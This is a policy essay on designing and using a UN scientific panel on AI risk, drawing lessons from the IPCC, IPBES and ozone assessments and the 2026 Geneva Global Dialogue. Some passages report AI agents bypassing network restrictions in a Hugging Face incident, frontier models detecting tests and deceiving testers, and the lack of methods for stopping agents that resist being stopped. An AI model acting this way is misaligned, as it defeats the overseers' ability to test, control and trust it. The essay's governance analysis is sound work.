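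The most detailed criticism came two weeks later from Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They ask why the Panel chose this incident first, and why it treated the break-in mainly as a fault in the agents' goals rather than as careless security at a company. They also dislike phrases that suggest human motives, such as saying that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward. They think the brief should have given more weight to making companies pay for the damage.

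They are right to question the choice of incident, because a brief gives its subject more prominence than a paragraph in an annual report would, and the Panel hasn't published how it picks topics. Their complaint about framing is only partly fair. The brief does discuss liability, and it attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". Poor security explains how the agents got out, but a negotiator also needs to know why they tried, because better security at one company would not remove that risk elsewhere. An outside reviewer would probably have caught the "willingly" sentence, and delaying the brief by a week for such a review would have done little harm.

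### The evidence dilemma

Faster reports are meant to help with the evidence dilemma. Governments that wait for solid evidence may act too late, but a rule passed on thin evidence may do no good or block something useful. Which mistake is worse depends on the risk. Waiting is worse when thousands of people could download a dangerous model, because a government can't recall the copies, whereas it can repeal a reporting rule that proves needless.

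Speeding up the report shortens only part of the delay. Suppose researchers need a year to confirm an early sign of danger, the next annual report is six months away, and governments then take two years to agree on a rule. The total delay is 42 months, or between 6 and 10.5 doublings. Publishing a brief after two months instead of six would save four months, or at most one doubling. The longest delays in this example are in the research and the negotiation, so it would help more to let governments start talking before the research is finished. To do that, they need a report that can describe unsettled evidence without overstating it.

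### Stating how sure the authors are

The IPCC gives its authors two scales. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. Likelihood, as in "very likely", expresses a probability, and authors should use it only when they can estimate one. IPBES has a simpler scheme with four labels:

| | High agreement | Low agreement |
|---|---|---|
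| Much good evidence | Well established | Unresolved |
| Little evidence | Established but incomplete | Inconclusive |

The IPBES labels would suit AI well, because they separate a shortage of studies from a disagreement among experts. More research is the obvious response to a shortage, but it may not settle a disagreement. Findings in the brief on the Hugging Face incident would get different labels. The finding that the agents bypassed network restrictions is probably "well established". The explanation of why they did so looks closer to "unresolved", given the objections from Tucker and colleagues. The brief says that some experts find human extinction plausible, others think it highly unlikely, and no reliable estimate exists. That would count as "inconclusive", and a delegate could quickly see that it rests on much weaker evidence than the account of the break-in.

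Graded terms also let a body report early and revise later. In 1995 the IPCC reported only a "discernible" human influence on climate. It called human activity the likely main cause of recent warming in 2001, the very likely cause in 2007 and the extremely likely cause in 2013, and in 2021 it called human influence unequivocal. Governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, when the IPCC had gone no further than "discernible". But the IPCC took 26 years to move from "discernible" to "unequivocal", and an AI body that moved up one step per six-year report would be far too slow. Annual reports and briefs at least give it more chances to raise or lower its confidence.

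### Scenarios

Some questions can't be answered yet, such as how capable AI systems will be in three years. An assessment can avoid guessing by using scenarios, which describe what would follow if something happened. The IPCC, for example, sets out how much warming would result from several emissions paths and leaves governments to decide which one to aim for.

An AI assessment could do the same with the doubling rate. If the trend held for a year, systems would complete tasks three to eight times as long as today's. If it slowed to half its speed, the tasks would be about two to three times as long, and if progress stopped, they would stay the same length. The assessment could then list which safeguards would still work in each case and identify measurements that would show early on which case was happening. Negotiators could agree in advance to meet again if a measurement passed a certain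 level, even if they disagreed about whether it ever would.

Scenarios are easy to misuse, because a campaigner can quote the worst one as a prediction and an opponent can do the same with the mildest. Authors who include an extreme scenario should say what would have to happen for it to come true and, if they don't expect it to happen, label it as a test of the safeguards.

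## How negotiators receive and use a report

Governments may not use even an accurate, readable and timely report if they have no decision to make with it. The parties to the ozone treaty promised to review their controls in light of each assessment, but most assessment bodies have no such promise. *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025) points out that IPCC reports had no formal role in judging governments' collective progress until the Paris Agreement created the global stocktake. Before that, the reports' influence depended on how negotiators chose to use them.

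### Two years of questions before the Paris Agreement

In 2010 governments at the UN climate talks agreed to keep warming below 2°C. Small island states had wanted 1.5°C, so the parties also promised to review the goal between 2013 and 2015 and consider strengthening it. They set up the Structured Expert Dialogue for this review, a series of meetings where delegates questioned scientists directly.

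The IPCC was publishing its fifth assessment at the time, so its authors could present each volume soon after it came out. More than 70 experts took part over four sessions, and delegates could return to the next session with further questions. Delegates did not have to negotiate a text during the sessions. The two facilitators, Andreas Fischlin from Switzerland and Zou Ji from China, wrote the final report themselves in 2015. They concluded that governments should stop treating 2°C as a safe "guardrail" and see it as a "defence line", with less warming preferable. They also admitted that the science on 1.5°C was "less robust".

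Governments then disagreed about what to do with the report. Saudi Arabia resisted drawing conclusions from it, in Bonn that June and again in the technical talks at the Paris conference in December. Ministers settled the matter at the end of the conference by agreeing to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

It is hard to say how much of this the Structured Expert Dialogue achieved. The island states had campaigned for 1.5°C for years and would have continued without it, and more than 100 countries supported them by the time of the Paris conference. But opponents could no longer easily argue that 2°C was scientifically established as safe, because an official review had found otherwise. The coalition won the lower goal, and the dialogue probably helped by making that goal respectable.

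The parties also asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C, on which little research existed. Hughes and colleagues treat this as the best-known case of negotiators producing an idea that scientists then had to assess. An AI panel should expect similar requests. If governments agreed on a limit for some dangerous capability, they would soon want to know how anyone could measure it.

### Four governments refuse to "welcome" a report

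IPCC governments approved the summary of the 1.5°C report in South Korea in October 2018. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, Poland, the Maldives, on behalf of the small island states, asked for a text that would "welcome" the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. Decisions at the talks require consensus, so the proposed text failed. The conference's final decision welcomed the report's "timely completion" but not the report itself.

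The argument continued in Bonn the following June, when Saudi Arabia wanted more attention to the report's gaps and uncertainties. The parties ended their formal discussion of the report with a short text that contained no commitments.

All four governments belonged to the IPCC, and none had blocked the summary. Katowice suggests that line-by-line approval binds governments to the findings in a narrower sense than its supporters often claim. A government that approves a summary accepts that it fairly reflects the chapters, but does not endorse the findings or promise to act on them. The US had already put this view in the IPCC's minutes, so it was consistent, though unhelpful, when it argued in Katowice that "welcome" would imply endorsement.

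The findings entered the talks despite the four governments' objections. According to the approved summary, limiting warming to 1.5°C would mean cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reaching net zero around 2050. In Glasgow in 2021, the parties wrote almost exactly those figures into the conference's main decision. All four governments were parties to that decision, though the US had a different president by then.

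The dispute over whether to "welcome" the document mattered less than it seemed to at the time, because negotiators could use a number with a date attached either way. Government approval may have helped, since delegates had already argued over the sentence containing that number. But approval can't be essential, because parties to the ozone treaty regularly act on figures that no government approved.

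### How a biodiversity assessment shaped the 2022 agreement

IPBES published its first global assessment in May 2019, after governments had approved the summary. It estimated that about a million species faced extinction. It ranked the direct causes of nature's decline: changes in land and sea use, direct exploitation such as fishing and hunting, climate change, pollution, and invasive species. It found that governments would miss most of the targets they had set for 2020.

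Parties to the UN biodiversity convention therefore needed new targets and had a recent account of why the old ones had failed. In December 2022 they adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, with 23 targets for 2030. The framework cites the IPBES assessment by name near the start and repeats the million-species figure and the ranking of causes. Several of its targets each address one of those causes.

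The IPBES assessment described the problem, but it had less influence on how much governments promised to do about it in the negotiations. The best-known target, to conserve 30% of land and sea, owed more to a separate campaign by conservation scientists and a coalition of governments.

This worked even though the agreement came three and a half years after the report, a gap due partly to the pandemic. The causes of species loss hardly changed in that time. A description of frontier AI from mid-2019 would have been almost useless to a negotiator in December 2022, the month after ChatGPT came out.

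### When a government leaves the assessment body

In January 2026 the US government announced it would withdraw from the IPCC and IPBES, along with the UN climate convention and dozens of other international organisations. It had already kept its delegation away from the IPCC's meeting in Hangzhou in February 2025. American scientists can still write for the IPCC, but their government gives up its say over outlines and summaries.

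American delegations had helped approve IPCC summaries since 1990, but a later administration still left. Approval therefore commits, at most, the government in office at the time, which weakens one of the main arguments for copying the IPCC. An AI panel that softened its findings to keep a powerful government from leaving could lose it anyway.

### What helps governments use an assessment

Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell examined what a planned panel on antimicrobial resistance could learn from the IPCC. They drew on Hughes's research since 2008 and on roundtables and interviews. They invited 28 people, mostly IPCC participants or researchers who study the IPCC, and 14 took part.

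The main lesson is that officials begin using a report long before it is published. An official who compiles a country's comments on a draft has to read it, consult other departments and work out what the findings mean at home. By the time the report appears, that official already knows it and has a position on it, which one participant called "ownership".

How far a report travels within a government also depends on which official does this work. Most of the IPCC's national contact points are in environment or climate departments or weather services. If they lack the authority to involve the rest of the government, the finance ministry may never hear about the report. This problem would be harder for an AI panel, because a digital ministry might receive the report while the security services and the trade ministry made the decisions.

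Later, short headline statements help officials brief ministers, and campaign groups take the findings to people who would never read the report. Hughes and colleagues also want the negotiating body to be held to account against the evidence, as the global stocktake is meant to do in the climate talks. A panel's designers can't arrange that alone, because it depends on the rules of the negotiation.

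There are two reasons for caution. Only about 40 of the IPCC's 195 members are active in its meetings, according to Hughes and colleagues, so most governments can't have gained much sense of ownership by taking part. And people who have given years to the IPCC are likely to believe that taking part pays off, so interviews with them can't show whether countries that review drafts act on the findings more often than countries that don't.

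Some roundtable participants thought that governments could agree on the outline and review the drafts without approving the summary, which would leave the final wording to the authors. If they are right, an assessment can get most of the political benefit of involving governments without giving any of them a veto. The UN AI Panel does not involve governments in either the outline or the draft review, so officials first see its findings when everyone else does.

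### The route from the UN AI Panel to governments

Governments receive the Panel's findings through a series of meetings that the General Assembly created in 2025. The first full round took place in 2026, and the second ends with a decision that could affect the Panel.

| Date | Step | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June 2026 | The Panel's co-chairs brief the General Assembly | Ask questions, before the report is out |
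| 1 July 2026 | The Panel publishes its preliminary report | Receive it on the same day as the public |
| 6–7 July 2026 | First Global Dialogue, Geneva | Hear the findings and make statements |
| 8 September 2026 | The Dialogue's Co-Chairs publish their summary | Nothing; the Co-Chairs write it |
| 16 October 2026 | The Assembly's president appoints new Co-Chairs | Begin to prepare the second round |
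| 3–4 May 2027 | Second Global Dialogue, New York | Discuss AI governance with the Panel's next annual report before them |
| By September 2027 | Consultations on "common understandings" | Negotiate an agreed text |
| September 2027 | High-level review of the Global Digital Compact | Consider that text; may decide whether the Panel continues |

The first round was awkwardly timed, because delegates questioned the co-chairs before receiving the report and then had only five days to read it before Geneva.

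### One hour in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The programme, reproduced in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, gave the Panel one hour. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript, records that Bengio and Ressa spoke first, and then seven members each presented one working group's findings. Every delegate had a copy of the report on their chair.

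Bengio reminded the delegates that the report made no policy recommendations, then gave his own view: "Member states and the public need to wake up." He was probably right to separate the two, though a delegate who wanted to dismiss the report as advocacy could quote him. Ressa urged the ministers to "argue with the evidence", but they had no chance to do so in that session, which ended without questions and was followed by government speeches.

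Heads of state and government had five minutes each, and other national speakers had three. Of the first five leaders to speak, only Luc Frieden, the prime minister of Luxembourg, mentioned the report. He called it useful and said it would help political leaders make the right choices. The leaders of Estonia, Georgia and Libya and the vice-president of El Salvador talked about their own policies and concerns. Officials usually draft such speeches well in advance, so this doesn't mean that the four had rejected the findings, but the format didn't require them to respond. By contrast, the Structured Expert Dialogue gave climate delegates two years to ask questions, and it had a specific question to answer.

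UN Secretary-General António Guterres did the most to turn the findings into proposals. He drew three warnings from the Panel's work, about the speed of AI, the concentration of power and the loss of shared truth. He set out four priorities of his own: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Under safety, he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and a pledge on child safety. Companies would have to test systems that children can access, prevent sexual images of children, and connect children in distress to a person.

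This division of labour is sensible because it let the scientists stay out of policy while someone in political office made the recommendations. But whoever makes the recommendations also decides which findings to pass on. Bengio had told the same meeting that frontier models can recognise tests and deceive the people running them. Guterres warned that AI systems were acting with less human oversight, but he did not mention deception.

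### What governments took from the report

The first Co-Chairs of the Global Dialogue, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September. It is their own account of the meeting, so no government had to agree to it. They saw four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

1. AI holds promise for development but has wide-ranging implications, and countries need the capacity to use it as well as access.
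2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, and closing them will take investment and cooperation.
3. Governments and companies must consider human rights, and particularly the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
4. Governing AI takes cooperation between governments, companies and others, and the UN is well placed to host it because every country belongs.

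A comparison with what the Panel's members presented in Geneva shows which findings reached this list.

| Finding presented in Geneva | Place in the four areas |
|---|---|
| A few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data and talent | The subject of the second area |
| AI serves only a few of the world's 7,000 languages well | Covered in general terms by the first area |
| People use AI to make sexual images of children, and chatbots have failed children in crisis | Reflected in the third area |
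| Data centres use growing amounts of energy and water | Absent |
| Advanced models can detect tests and deceive testers | Absent |
| No known technique guarantees that AI will follow instructions or laws | Absent |

ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* describes the Dialogue's four themes: opportunities and implications, AI divides, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. Every theme except safety has a matching area of convergence, although governments discussed safety for a whole session. The fourth area of convergence is about the need for cooperation, which is easier to agree on than what the cooperation should require.

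*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, reports a similar pattern in the governments' written statements. Access to technology was the one recurring theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments. The statements contained very little about where governments might deal with risks to peace and security. Governments also disagreed about human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights in their statement.

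According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups had asked for the Co-Chairs' summary to include prohibitions on, among other things, biometric mass surveillance and AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse. None of the four areas contains a prohibition.

Most of the governments in Geneva have no frontier developer on their territory. A minister from such a country can act on the finding about languages by funding a dataset or asking for help with one, but has no obvious way to act on the finding that models deceive their testers. The delegates' selection was therefore fairly rational, and it does not show that they had not read the report. But it left the gravest findings to the few governments that could act on them. The Panel could help by stating which kinds of decision each finding bears on, without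 saying what to decide.

Costa Rica made the most practical and most modest proposal in Geneva, "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). Countries would keep their own rules but share terminology, comparable risk categories, and ways of reporting incidents and testing systems in several languages. This would help the Panel as well as regulators, because the Panel can't compare incidents that every country records differently.

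### What Washington and Beijing want

The US government objects to the UN's role in governing AI, as it did when it voted against the Panel's members. At the UN in 2025, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, and CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes the US as alone in pushing back. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). Eleven days before the Geneva meeting, the State Department presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on technology supply. Jacob Helberg, the official who introduced the declaration, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (IANS's *US rejects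 global AI governance* (2026)).

China supports the forum and wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. But its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke mostly about helping other countries build capacity. He defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without having to take sides, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). That definition suits China, whose companies offer cheap, downloadable models. Xinhua's account of his remarks includes nothing about testing frontier models or limiting what they can do.

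Neither of the two leading AI powers took up the Panel's findings on loss of control, the United States because it rejects the UN's role and China because it emphasised something else. China's support is still valuable because it keeps Chinese experts and officials in the process, and the Chinese government might accept common tests more easily from the UN than from a group led by the United States.

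Smaller countries don't always think they have to choose between the United States and a UN process. El Salvador's vice-president told the Geneva meeting that his country had joined Pax Silica and signed a declaration on AI opportunities, while its ambassador was co-chairing the Dialogue. A UN process may therefore reach governments aligned with the United States even if it can't reach the US government.

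Some of the practical decisions may be made outside the Global Dialogue. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that officials at the AI for Good summit, held in Geneva the same week, describe technical standards as a more realistic route than treaties. A state-backed Chinese academy leads an effort there to build a shared system for testing AI models. Whoever writes such tests will influence what counts as a safe model, and a delegation that follows only the Global Dialogue could miss this work.

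### How the AI summits used the Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is written for a different forum, the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park. Each edition has come out shortly before a summit, but the summits have never required governments to respond to it.

The interim edition appeared days before the Seoul summit in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. Several of the companies had already published policies of that kind, so the commitments are weak evidence of the report's influence. At most, the report gave governments a reason to ask the other companies to do the same.

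The first full edition came out less than two weeks before the Paris summit of February 2025. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The US refused to sign the summit's declaration, and so did the UK, which had commissioned the report. The summits' official names also changed, from "Safety" at the first to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi. The report narrowed its subject to the risks of the most capable systems, while the meetings it was written for turned to investment and development.

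Relying on a forum that belongs to whichever government hosts it is a weakness, because the host can change the agenda every year and the writers can do nothing about it. The Global Dialogue at least has a mandate from the General Assembly and a standing place for the Panel's report, although the Geneva meeting shows that a place on the programme is not enough.

### Preparing for May 2027

The second round will be harder than the first because governments have to agree on a text. The new Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. That phrase could mean anything from a list of topics to agreed principles for testing. The previous Co-Chairs recorded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance.

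The bargaining that the UN AI Panel escaped will probably take place in these consultations. Delegates who could not remove a finding from the Panel's report can still keep it out of the common understandings. Leaving it out there is better than removing it from the report, since anyone can compare the two documents and see what governments omitted. But the comparison will matter only if somebody makes it, and the Panel has no formal role in the consultations.

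Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, and Rebecca Finlay of the non-profit Partnership on AI ran the safety session in Geneva. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they complain that scientists and diplomats are working on "separate tracks", with no structured way to talk to each other, and they think this is the first thing to fix. They want a formal channel from the Panel into the negotiations before May. They also propose a trust fund, like the IPCC's, so that poorer governments and researchers can attend.

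Joris de Mooij, a researcher at New York University, reaches a similar conclusion in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). He sees the Panel and the Dialogue as separate processes that are most valuable when governments use them together. He proposes that the Co-Chairs treat the Panel's work as a "scientific compass" for the consultations and the structure of the second Dialogue. The evidence would then help determine which subjects governments discuss. In Geneva, by contrast, the organisers had fixed the themes before the Panel published anything.

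His proposal needs no new resolution, because the Co-Chairs already design the programme and run the consultations. However, they would have to choose among the Panel's findings, as Guterres did, and a government that disliked their choice could blame the Panel. They could reduce that risk by asking governments for written questions, passing them to the Panel and publishing the answers before anyone drafts the text. That would give the Panel something like the specific question that made the Structured Expert Dialogue useful.

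The Panel's next annual report is due for the meeting in May, ten months after the first. If the Panel again publishes only days before the meeting, the Co-Chairs' winter consultations will have relied on evidence from mid-2026. The Panel could partly avoid this by giving delegates its main findings on capabilities in a thematic brief early in 2027.

The UN will also have a new Secretary-General from January. Chatham House notes that Guterres's successor can't abolish the Dialogue, because the General Assembly created it, but could give it less priority. In 2026 Guterres announced the Panel's findings, interpreted them and proposed how to respond. If the new Secretary-General is less interested, the Co-Chairs will have to do more of that work themselves, just as governments begin to consider whether the Panel should continue.

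## Choosing a design for frontier AI risk

When governments review the UN's digital agreement in September 2027, they can redesign the UN AI Panel as well as decide whether it continues. They can draw on several proposals, most of which borrow from the IPCC, though not always the same part of it.

An early proposal, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, called for an "independent, expert-led body" to tell governments what AI could do and what was coming. Days before the Bletchley summit, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) listed design principles for such a body in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. The colleagues included Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google. But the IPCC combines expert leadership with government approval of its summaries, and later proposals differ mainly over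 how to handle government approval.

### One slow report and one fast one

In a Carnegie Endowment paper that grew out of a July 2024 expert workshop, Pouget and colleagues argue that no single report can be fast, rigorous, broad and acceptable to every government. Covering more subjects attracts more countries but slows the work, and relying on peer-reviewed research leaves out much of what companies know. They therefore propose two reports.

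The UN would produce the slower of two reports, over a cycle of several years. Governments and scientists would write it together, covering the benefits of AI as well as a wide range of risks. A separate body would report at least once a year on the most advanced systems. Independent academics would control the text of this report, and policymakers would do little beyond endorsing the questions it addresses. The UN could formally request the yearly report as an input, but the academics could publish it without waiting for the UN.

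Pouget and colleagues considered three hosts for the yearly report and found a weakness in each. The network of national AI safety institutes had technical knowledge, but at the time only ten countries and the EU had committed to having an institute. The OECD had long experience of annual reports but was unlikely to include China as an equal partner. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body, was less politically contentious but often depended on funding for single projects.

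They also warned that a purely scientist-led panel inside the UN, which is roughly what the UN went on to build, could dilute the findings on AI risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The dilution has not happened so far, since the Panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident was quite blunt. The warning about legitimacy looks more accurate, because governments in Geneva largely passed over the findings on testing and control.

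The weakness of the Carnegie plan is that the two reports could undermine each other. Governments would have endorsed only the older report, so a government that disliked a new finding could cite that report against it. This would probably happen often because AI changes so quickly.

### A council of forty states

Robert Trager, a core contributor to the Carnegie paper, co-wrote a different plan eight months later, while governments were negotiating the zero draft of the UN resolution. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) tried to give governments a say in a yearly report without the delays of consensus.

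One proposed design has three layers. Four working groups, each with 15 to 20 specialists, would report every six months. Each group could include up to three people with industry ties. An expert committee of 15 to 20 people, none with current ties to industry or government, would combine the groups' work into an annual report. Above them, a council of 40 member states, elected by the General Assembly for three years, would approve both the experts and the report.

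The experts' text would be the default. Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority. Approving the report would take the same majority if consensus failed. Morse and colleagues point to similar councils in civil aviation and nuclear energy. They expect governments that have had some influence over a report to publicise and use it more.

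The two-thirds rule is an improvement on consensus, but the council's power over appointments is worrying. The experts would serve renewable two-year terms, so a group of states that failed to change a finding could later refuse to reappoint the people who wrote it.

### A conference instead of a panel

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes giving the job of forming a scientific consensus to NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference with more than 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024. Researchers already produce evidence and the International AI Safety Report synthesises it, but he found nobody forming a consensus. He wrote before the UN formed its Panel, and added a footnote suggesting that President Trump's remarks to the UN in September 2025 might have jeopardised the Panel's role. The Panel has since published a report and a brief without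 American support.

He proposes starting with small trials. NeurIPS could set up a standing working group, run a special track for policy papers for one year, or hold debates and survey researchers before and after the conference. Suitable subjects would be questions that depend heavily on technical knowledge. For example, researchers might try to agree on which tests of a model's hacking ability are valid, or whether the computing power used to train a model is a good way to decide which models a law covers.

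Bommasani expects some researchers to object that policy is outside the conference's scope, and he replies that it already accepts papers on policy. He expects others to object that AI researchers disagree too much. He answers that climate scientists did too, and that people who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on how to measure it.

The second reply is good, but a bigger problem with the proposal is that no negotiator would be waiting for the result. The AI industry also funds much of the conference and sends many of its attendees, which Bommasani admits and would manage with conflict-of-interest rules. The surveys are most worth copying, because they would show a UN panel how widely researchers outside its 40 members share a view. Bommasani also warns that parallel attempts to form a consensus can split it, which is another difficulty for Carnegie's pair of reports.

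### Does independence make a panel irrelevant?

*The Science of AI Is Too Important to Be Left to the Scientists* makes the bluntest argument for involving governments, claiming that on global issues "scientific independence is often a recipe for political irrelevance". The Carnegie paper reasons that rigour alone does not persuade a government to act on a finding, particularly if its officials had no part in the work and the report omits its concerns. Hughes and colleagues similarly advise designing a panel with the people who will have to act on its findings.

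The best evidence for this view comes from the climate talks. According to the German research institute SWP (2025), negotiators there do not usually question the account of climate change that governments have agreed on in IPCC summaries. The dispute in Katowice was an exception, but a panel that settles the facts for most meetings is still useful.

The first argument for insulation is that it helps people trust the assessment. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the UN AI Panel's members that their independence from governments, companies and the UN itself would help keep their advice "impartial and trusted" (United Nations). Tucker and colleagues doubt that the Panel has shown its independence, but they agree that its value lies in being independent. Without independence, they write, the Panel would be hard to distinguish from the many interest groups already involved in AI governance.

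Government approval alone has not made the IPCC's findings politically effective. In *A Model at Its Limits*, Bremer and Wagner report that many people inside and outside the IPCC see a persistent disconnect between its work and meaningful political action. Some reports have been influential without intergovernmental approval, most clearly those of the ozone panels. Pouget and colleagues give another example, the 2006 Stern Review on the economics of climate change, which the British government commissioned and the UN then drew on.

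Governments can influence an assessment's questions or its answers, and the irrelevance argument fails to separate the two. The parties to the ozone treaty set the questions but leave the answers to their panels, and those panels are far from irrelevant. The biodiversity assessment of the 1990s failed partly because it lacked questions from governments. The record therefore supports involving governments early much more strongly than giving them a vote on the text. But there are only a few such cases, and the ozone panels had unusually willing parties, so government approval of the text may still add something that these examples can't show.

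### One finding, four designs

Suppose an assessment contains the sentence "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking," which is close to what members of the UN AI Panel told delegates in Geneva. Suppose also that the evidence supports that sentence, but a leading AI state objects because its companies sell such systems.

Under line-by-line consensus, the objecting delegate would start by questioning the wording. "Reliable" and "highly autonomous" have no fixed meaning, and she could fairly point out that developers do stop AI agents every day. She would then propose saying that methods "continue to develop". The authors would check the chapter and find this true, so they could argue only that it leaves out the main point. Other delegations would defend the original, the chair would send everyone to a huddle, and by the last night the choice might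 be between the weaker sentence and none. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, told Al-Monitor (2025) that only once, in 1995, had a session failed to approve a summary and passed it to the next session. Since sessions nearly always produce a text, delegations focus their pressure on individual sentences.

The wording "No published method has been shown to stop an AI agent that is trying to avoid being stopped" would have made this harder, because a delegate would then have had to name such a method.

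In the Oxford council, the objector can add a footnote alone but needs allies to amend the sentence. An amendment takes a two-thirds majority, which is 27 votes if all 40 members vote. Approving the report takes the same majority, so 14 states voting against it can block it.

Those 14 states could use that power to get an amendment by refusing to approve the report until the sentence changes. They would need only 13 of the other 26 to prefer a softer report to no report. So a determined third of the council might in practice get most of the changes that formally require a two-thirds vote. The working groups' own reports would limit the damage, because they could come out without the council's approval.

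The result also depends on who sits on the council and who votes. If the seats matched UN membership, the Group of 77 and China, with 134 of 193 countries, would hold about 28 and could amend any sentence if they voted together. If abstentions did not count and only 30 states voted, 20 could amend a sentence and 11 could block the report. Morse and colleagues do not specify how to treat abstentions, but a founding resolution should. Even so, a state that wants to block the report may find it difficult to recruit 13 allies. When the US opposed the UN AI Panel's membership in February 2026, only Paraguay voted with it.

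With an ozone-style panel, the objector would have its best chance to influence the assessment before the experts began work. Governments might plan to ask, "How reliably can people stop highly autonomous AI systems?" The objector could try to limit the question to systems already on sale, which would exclude those that companies use internally. Once the experts had answered, it could question them in a meeting and ask for a supplementary report, but their original answer would stand. The remaining dispute would be about whether governments should act on that answer.

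Under the present UN AI Panel, the objecting government would probably first see the sentence on the day of publication. A Panel member who disagreed could refuse to sign, and the report would record the refusal at the end. The government could criticise the finding at the Global Dialogue, keep it out of the "common understandings", and take it into account when the Panel came up for renewal.

| Design | States needed to change the sentence | What a minister might read | Where the objector goes next |
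|---|---|---|---|
| Line-by-line consensus | One, if it is persistent and the authors accept the new wording | "Methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems continue to develop" | It has most of what it wanted |
| Oxford council | 27 of 40 | The original, with a footnote naming the objector | The vote on the whole report, then the next list of experts |
| Ozone-style panel | No number is enough | The original, as the answer to a question from governments | The talks on what to do |
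| UN AI Panel today | No number is enough | The original | The Global Dialogue's agreed text and the 2027 review |

The consensus version's one advantage is that the objector would have agreed to whatever survived. But negotiators can do almost nothing with an agreement that methods "continue to develop". The other three designs would probably keep the original sentence, and only the ozone version would also link it to a decision.

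### Let governments ask and experts answer

The UN AI Panel could gain most of the ozone panels' advantages without a treaty. The combination described here is an inference from the cases. Nobody has published it as a proposal or tried it as a whole.

The process would begin with written questions, which any government could send the Panel each year. Governments would name the decision each question was meant to inform, and the Panel would publish all the questions. No government could block another's question, which would avoid the IPCC's fights over report outlines. The Panel would choose which questions to answer, explain why it left out the rest, and keep perhaps a third of each report for subjects nobody had raised.

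This would help the Panel avoid writing a report that no negotiator needs. But 193 governments can produce many overlapping questions, and merging them would take a lot of staff time and give whoever did it some influence over the agenda. A more serious objection is that governments ask about what they already want to do. The governments in Geneva would probably have sent a dozen questions about access to computing power for every one about models that deceive their testers. Reserving part of the report for other subjects would help, but the experts would still have less time for them.

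The experts would then be responsible for the findings and would approve each headline sentence together in a meeting, as the ozone scientists do. Governments could not bargain away a finding at the last minute. They could say that they had never agreed to it, but this drawback is smaller than it seems, because government approval did not stop four governments from doing much the same in Katowice.

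Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that experts' decisions about what counts as a risk or an opportunity inevitably reflect political assumptions, even when the experts promise balance. This is right, and no approval rule will fix the problem. If governments put their questions to the Panel publicly, its priorities would at least be easier to challenge, since anyone could see what it had chosen to ignore.

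### Put comments and dissent on the record

Governments would have four weeks to comment on the full draft before publication. They could point out where it slips into policy advice and correct mistakes about their own laws. The Panel would publish their comments and its replies alongside the report.

The extra work of answering review comments is manageable. The 2022 ozone assessment drew more than 3,500 comments on its first drafts. Answering that many at ten minutes each would take about 580 hours, or about 15 hours for each of the Panel's 40 members. The delay matters more, because comments and revisions might add three months. At the recent rate, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow by about 35% to 70% in that time.

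Some authors would also soften the draft to avoid a public quarrel, as IPCC authors sometimes do. Publishing the comments wouldn't prevent this. But a government that can't block the text has less leverage over them, so there should be less self-censorship than at the IPCC.

The report should also record disagreement among the experts. For each headline finding, it would state how many members agreed, and those who did not would sign a short note explaining why. Governments could add signed dissents in a separate annex. This borrows the Oxford footnote but drops the council's power to amend.

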